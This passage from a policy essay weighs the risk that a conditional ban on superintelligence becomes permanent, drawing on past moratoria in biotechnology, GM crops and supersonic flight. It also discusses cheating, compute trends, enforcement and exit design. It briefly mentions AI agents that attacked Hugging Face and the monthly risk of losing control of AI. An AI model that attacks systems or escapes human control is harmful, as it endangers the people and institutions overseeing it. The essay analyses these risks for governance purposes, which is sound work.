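| US funding of gain-of-function research | October 2014 to December 2017 | A new government policy | The federal government | Funding reopened, then stopped again in 2025 |
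| EU approval of new genetically modified crops | 1998 to 2004 | Laws on labelling and tracing | EU institutions and member governments | Imports resumed, but almost no cultivation |
| US civil supersonic flight over land | From 1973 | None | The Federal Aviation Administration | President Trump ordered its repeal in 2025 |

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues published a letter asking scientists to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is DNA that researchers have joined together from different sources. One kind involved genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins, and the other involved DNA from cancer-causing and other animal viruses, according to *Trust in Science*, an article on gene editing. Seven months later, scientists at the Asilomar conference in California ended most of the halt. They agreed on precautions that matched the danger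 of each experiment and kept only the riskiest off limits.

The people who imposed this moratorium could also lift it, and many of them wanted to get back to work. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi 2025) describes how Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, while the moratorium was still in force. One of the inventors co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Yi also notes that a San Francisco laboratory broke the post-Asilomar rules in the race to clone the insulin gene.

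Gain-of-function research, as meant here, makes a pathogen more contagious or more deadly. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) describes two halts to it. In January 2012, influenza researchers agreed to stop making H5N1 bird flu more transmissible between mammals for 60 days, but the halt lasted a year. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding such work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses until it had adopted a new policy. Agency heads could exempt research that was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security. The health department issued its policy in December 2017, ending the pause for its own grants. Other departments never issued one, so their pause stayed in force.

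The later history is less reassuring, because almost the same exit condition that led to a reopening in 2017 led to a ban in 2026. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another suspension, which, according to Lathrop GPM's *Trump Executive Order Restricts Funding for Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*, was again to last until the government had completed a new policy. That policy, issued in July 2026, turned the suspension into a prohibition. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes some research as work that should not go ahead "in any circumstance". The scope also grew from three groups of viruses in 2014 to potentially any biological agent, although Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) notes that borderline projects can still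 get money after an independent review. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that 40 projects paused in 2025 will stay paused. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

The EU stopped approving new genetically modified crops in autumn 1998, and in June 1999 five of its governments declared that they would block approvals until it had laws on labelling the products and tracing them through the food chain. The EU passed those laws in 2003 and approved a modified sweetcorn for import in May 2004. Meeting the condition restarted approvals for import, but hardly at all for cultivation. National governments rarely agree to approve a crop for cultivation, and since 2015 each has been able to forbid it at home, which more than half have done. The only modified crop that European farmers grow commercially is a type of maize that the EU approved in 1998.

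The American rule on supersonic flight had no exit condition. It limited speed instead of noise, so a quiet supersonic aircraft would still have broken it. The Federal Aviation Administration could have changed the rule at any time, but for decades hardly any company had a reason to ask. Congress had stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, two years before the rule. President Trump ordered its repeal only after start-ups had begun to build supersonic aircraft.

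### What the cases have in common

The halts of 1974 and 2014 ended because people could meet the conditions for lifting them by finishing a task, such as holding a conference or writing a policy, and because influential researchers wanted to resume. The ban on supersonic flight lasted because nobody had to do anything to keep it in force and few people lost much from it. European governments that disliked genetically modified crops could block approvals themselves, and their farmers could plant ordinary crops instead.

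If this pattern holds, a ban on superintelligence would face strong pressure to end. Some of the world's richest companies want to build it, and patients would join them in opposing the ban if they believed superintelligence would bring cures. But the vetoes that the MIRI draft gives the United States and China could keep the ban in place, as reluctant governments did in Europe.

Four cases are too few to estimate how often moratoria become permanent, and people tend to remember the dramatic ones. Adding others, such as Germany's reactor closures of 2011, which began as a three-month halt, doesn't settle the matter. None of the four involved a technology that most experts on either side expected to kill everyone, and none was a worldwide ban with inspectors. American farmers grew genetically modified crops throughout Europe's halt, and other countries continued to fund virus research. Bostrom's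 fear about a regime with no outside competitors therefore remains untested.

### How likely permanence would have to be

Without a reliable estimate, one can still ask how high the chance of permanence would have to be to make a conditional ban a mistake. Let *p*₀ be the launch risk today, *p*₁ the risk when the ban ends, and *q* the chance that it never ends. As in the earlier comparison, *s* is the value of a future without superintelligence, as a share of the value of a future with a safe one. Launching now is worth 1 − *p*₀. The ban is worth (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*₁) + *q* × *s*, so it is the better choice if

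*q* < (*p*₀ − *p*₁) / (1 − *p*₁ − *s*)

The table assumes that the ban would reduce launch risk to 1%.

| Launch risk today | Highest acceptable chance of permanence if *s* is 0 | If *s* is a half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 8% |
| 10% | 9% | 18% |
| 20% | 19% | 39% |
| 50% | 49% | 100% |

If the launch risk is 50%, a 50% chance that a ban becomes permanent would barely count against it. At 5%, even a small chance of permanence is enough to reject a ban, unless life without superintelligence would be nearly as good as life with it. These figures leave out other dangers and the people who would die while waiting, both of which lower the acceptable chance of permanence.

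### Covert and military development

A ban could move the work elsewhere without stopping it. Bostrom warns that an exemption for national security would shift AI from civilian companies to the armed forces, where he expects more destructive uses, less public scrutiny and perhaps less competent safety work. An international ban could also tempt some members to cheat. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975 and had no inspectors, and then secretly ran an enormous germ-weapons programme.

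Supporters answer that large data centres are much easier to find than a germ laboratory, and that a state that cheated would endanger itself. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) develops the second point with a model in which two states each choose to race or pause, and racing carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe that harms both. If the states consider the catastrophe bad enough, each does better to pause, even if it doesn't trust the other. If they consider it less bad, both may prefer a joint pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the weaker state may race while the leader pauses. If they fear losing the race more than the catastrophe, both race, especially when they are nearly level.

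Suppose, as a simplification, that a joint pause gives each state an even chance of winning safely later, while a state that cheats wins immediately unless catastrophe strikes, which has a 15% chance. If a safe win is worth 1, losing is worth 0 and catastrophe is worth −*C*, then cheating is worth 0.85 − 0.15*C* and pausing is worth 0.5. Cheating is the better choice only if *C* is below about 2.3. If safety research during the pause cut the risk to 5%, cheating would be better whenever *C* was below 9. A ban that succeeded in reducing the danger would therefore become harder to maintain, which is a reason to plan its end before a member decides to leave.

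Roussel and colleagues concede that the conditions for a stable moratorium currently look limited. They think states increasingly fear losing control of AI, but their evidence is mainly expert statements and polls, which are weak guides to what military planners believe. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, and the paper has not yet been peer-reviewed.

### Hardware and a sudden end

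Bostrom also worries that lifting the ban could cause a sudden jump in capability. If chips and algorithms had kept improving, developers could immediately train far more powerful systems, and the world would have had no chance to adapt to the steps in between. The price of computing has historically halved every two to three years, so at that rate the same money would buy roughly 16 times as much after ten years. Better algorithms would multiply that gain. In the extreme case he describes, the ban would hold until ordinary consumer hardware could run a superintelligence, and then no government could control it.

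The MIRI draft would avoid this jump by restricting research on chips and algorithms as well. A less restrictive option is to end the ban gradually, raising the limit on training a little at a time and testing the results before the next increase. That would spread out the jump, but only if governments could still enforce the intermediate limits once computing power had become much cheaper.

### Power in the hands of the enforcers

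To stop everyone from building superintelligence, governments would need strong controls, and Bostrom thinks this could make the world more totalitarian. Supporters of a ban reply that governments would only need to monitor a few chip factories and large data centres, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear material without governing the countries it inspects. They can also argue that superintelligence might concentrate power far more than any inspectorate would.

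The reply works for a short ban but gets weaker with time. If the computing needed for a given ability kept falling by a factor of three each year, a system that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would need fewer than 10²² after about eight and a half years. That is below the level at which the MIRI draft would begin supervising anyone. Enforcers would then have to monitor small companies and universities, and eventually individuals. To prevent this, they could suppress the research that makes training cheaper, but much of that research consists of ideas that people publish and discuss. A permanent ban would need either this monitoring or this suppression indefinitely, along with the threat of force against countries that refused to comply.

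### Longer exposure to existing AI

A halt would also mean living longer with today's AI, without the help that more advanced systems might give against its misuse. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on models that already existed, so a ban on stronger models would not have stopped them. At Gan's rate of about 0.2% a month, a ten-year halt would carry about a 21% risk of losing control if nobody improved the safeguards.

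Supporters of a ban expect people to improve today's models. Companies could fix known weaknesses and restrict who may use the most dangerous abilities, which is easier when new models do not arrive every few months. Supporters can also point out that a mistake with today's models is more likely to leave survivors who can correct it than a mistake with superintelligence. But open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are difficult to fix or recall, so extra time makes them less dangerous only if other defences improve.

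### Harm to the cause of safety

Several items on Bostrom's list concern politics. A pause that came too early might look pointless and make people unwilling to pause again. If people ignored warnings and no disaster followed, those who gave the warnings might be discredited. Campaigning might radicalise some people and drive AI companies to unite against safety researchers. Badly designed rules could add paperwork without reducing the danger, and an economic slump could make people more hostile to one another.

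Supporters have one piece of evidence against the second of these fears. More than 30,000 people signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause. No pause followed and no catastrophe came, yet the Future of Life Institute's later Statement attracted more than twice as many signatures. Bostrom himself accepts that even failed calls for a pause might do good, for example by increasing funding for safety research. There is no comparable evidence yet on what happens after a government imposes a pause that later seems unnecessary.

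### Whether anyone could show that the Statement's conditions had been met

The Statement sets two conditions for lifting the ban, scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, but doesn't specify who would judge whether they are met, how they would be measured, or when they would be reviewed. That is normal for a short appeal, but a law with the same wording would let its enforcers refuse to lift the ban indefinitely.

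Scientific consensus is the harder condition. Roussel and colleagues note that in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, up to 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. How far that share would have to fall depends on how consensus is defined. Consensus that superintelligence "will be done safely" would also have to cover the conduct of companies and governments, which AI researchers are not especially qualified to predict. The necessary experiments would be difficult to run under a ban, as noted earlier, and a minority who believe control is impossible would never agree, so a determined opponent could always cite them. The condition is workable only if somebody defines consensus as less than unanimity and safety as less than certainty.

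Polls can measure public support, but the public may not agree with scientists. In 2014 the Pew Research Center found that 88% of the American scientists it asked thought genetically modified food was safe to eat, compared with 37% of the public. Opinion can also change quickly once people see a technology work. Most Americans disapproved of in vitro fertilisation (IVF) in the late 1960s, but most approved after the first IVF baby was born healthy in 1978. A ban on superintelligence would prevent such a demonstration. People would have to judge it from weaker systems and what experts say, so public support could come many years after scientific consensus, if it came at all.

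### Designing a way out

Lifting a ban first requires that the body responsible for the decision still exists. From 1975 the US government would fund research on human IVF only if an ethics board had approved it. The board lapsed in 1980 and no administration replaced it, so the research could not get federal funding until Congress removed the requirement in 1993. A ban on superintelligence could guard against this by giving its review body permanent funding and a duty to publish its findings by fixed dates. Bostrom's worry about cohorts suggests that the body should include people who lose most by waiting, such as the old and the seriously ill.

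An expiry date puts the burden on those who want to continue the ban, as in Finke's proposal, described earlier, for a five-year term with two-year extensions. But a ban with an expiry date can still be renewed indefinitely. Since 1996, a clause in Congress's annual spending laws has forbidden federal funding for research that destroys human embryos, and Congress has renewed it every year. A ban can also lapse because governments disagree about something else. If each renewal had a 10% chance of failing for such reasons, a ban with five-year terms would have a 73% chance of lasting twenty years. With two-year terms, the chance would be 39%. A long halt therefore needs fairly long terms, or a rule that the limits stay in force for a few months after a failed vote.

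Scheduled reviews avoid accidental lapses but can be a formality. A 2018 law required the FAA to reconsider its ban on supersonic flight every two years from 2020, and the ban remained until the president intervened. A review has more force if the law states in advance what evidence would require a change. For superintelligence, that evidence might be good results from the test across model generations described earlier, together with a panel's median estimate of launch risk falling below a stated figure, where both supporters and critics choose the panel. Bostrom thinks that, in theory, rules allowing development once it meets safety standards might be better than an outright ban, but he doubts that anyone could specify the standards precisely enough.

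Relaxing a ban in steps would make it easier to decide whether to lift it, because officials would only have to judge whether the next small increase in capability was safe. They could stop or reverse course if an increase went badly, as long as the new system was still too weak to resist. The final step to superintelligence would be irreversible, so it would still need a separate, much stricter decision.

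Bostrom describes a more modest arrangement for a time when the United States and China are both close to building dangerous systems. Both would suspend large training runs for a fixed period, and inspectors would check that their biggest data centres were idle. Work would then resume unless the two agreed otherwise. Such a pause is much less likely to become permanent, but it improves safety only as much as researchers can manage in that time.
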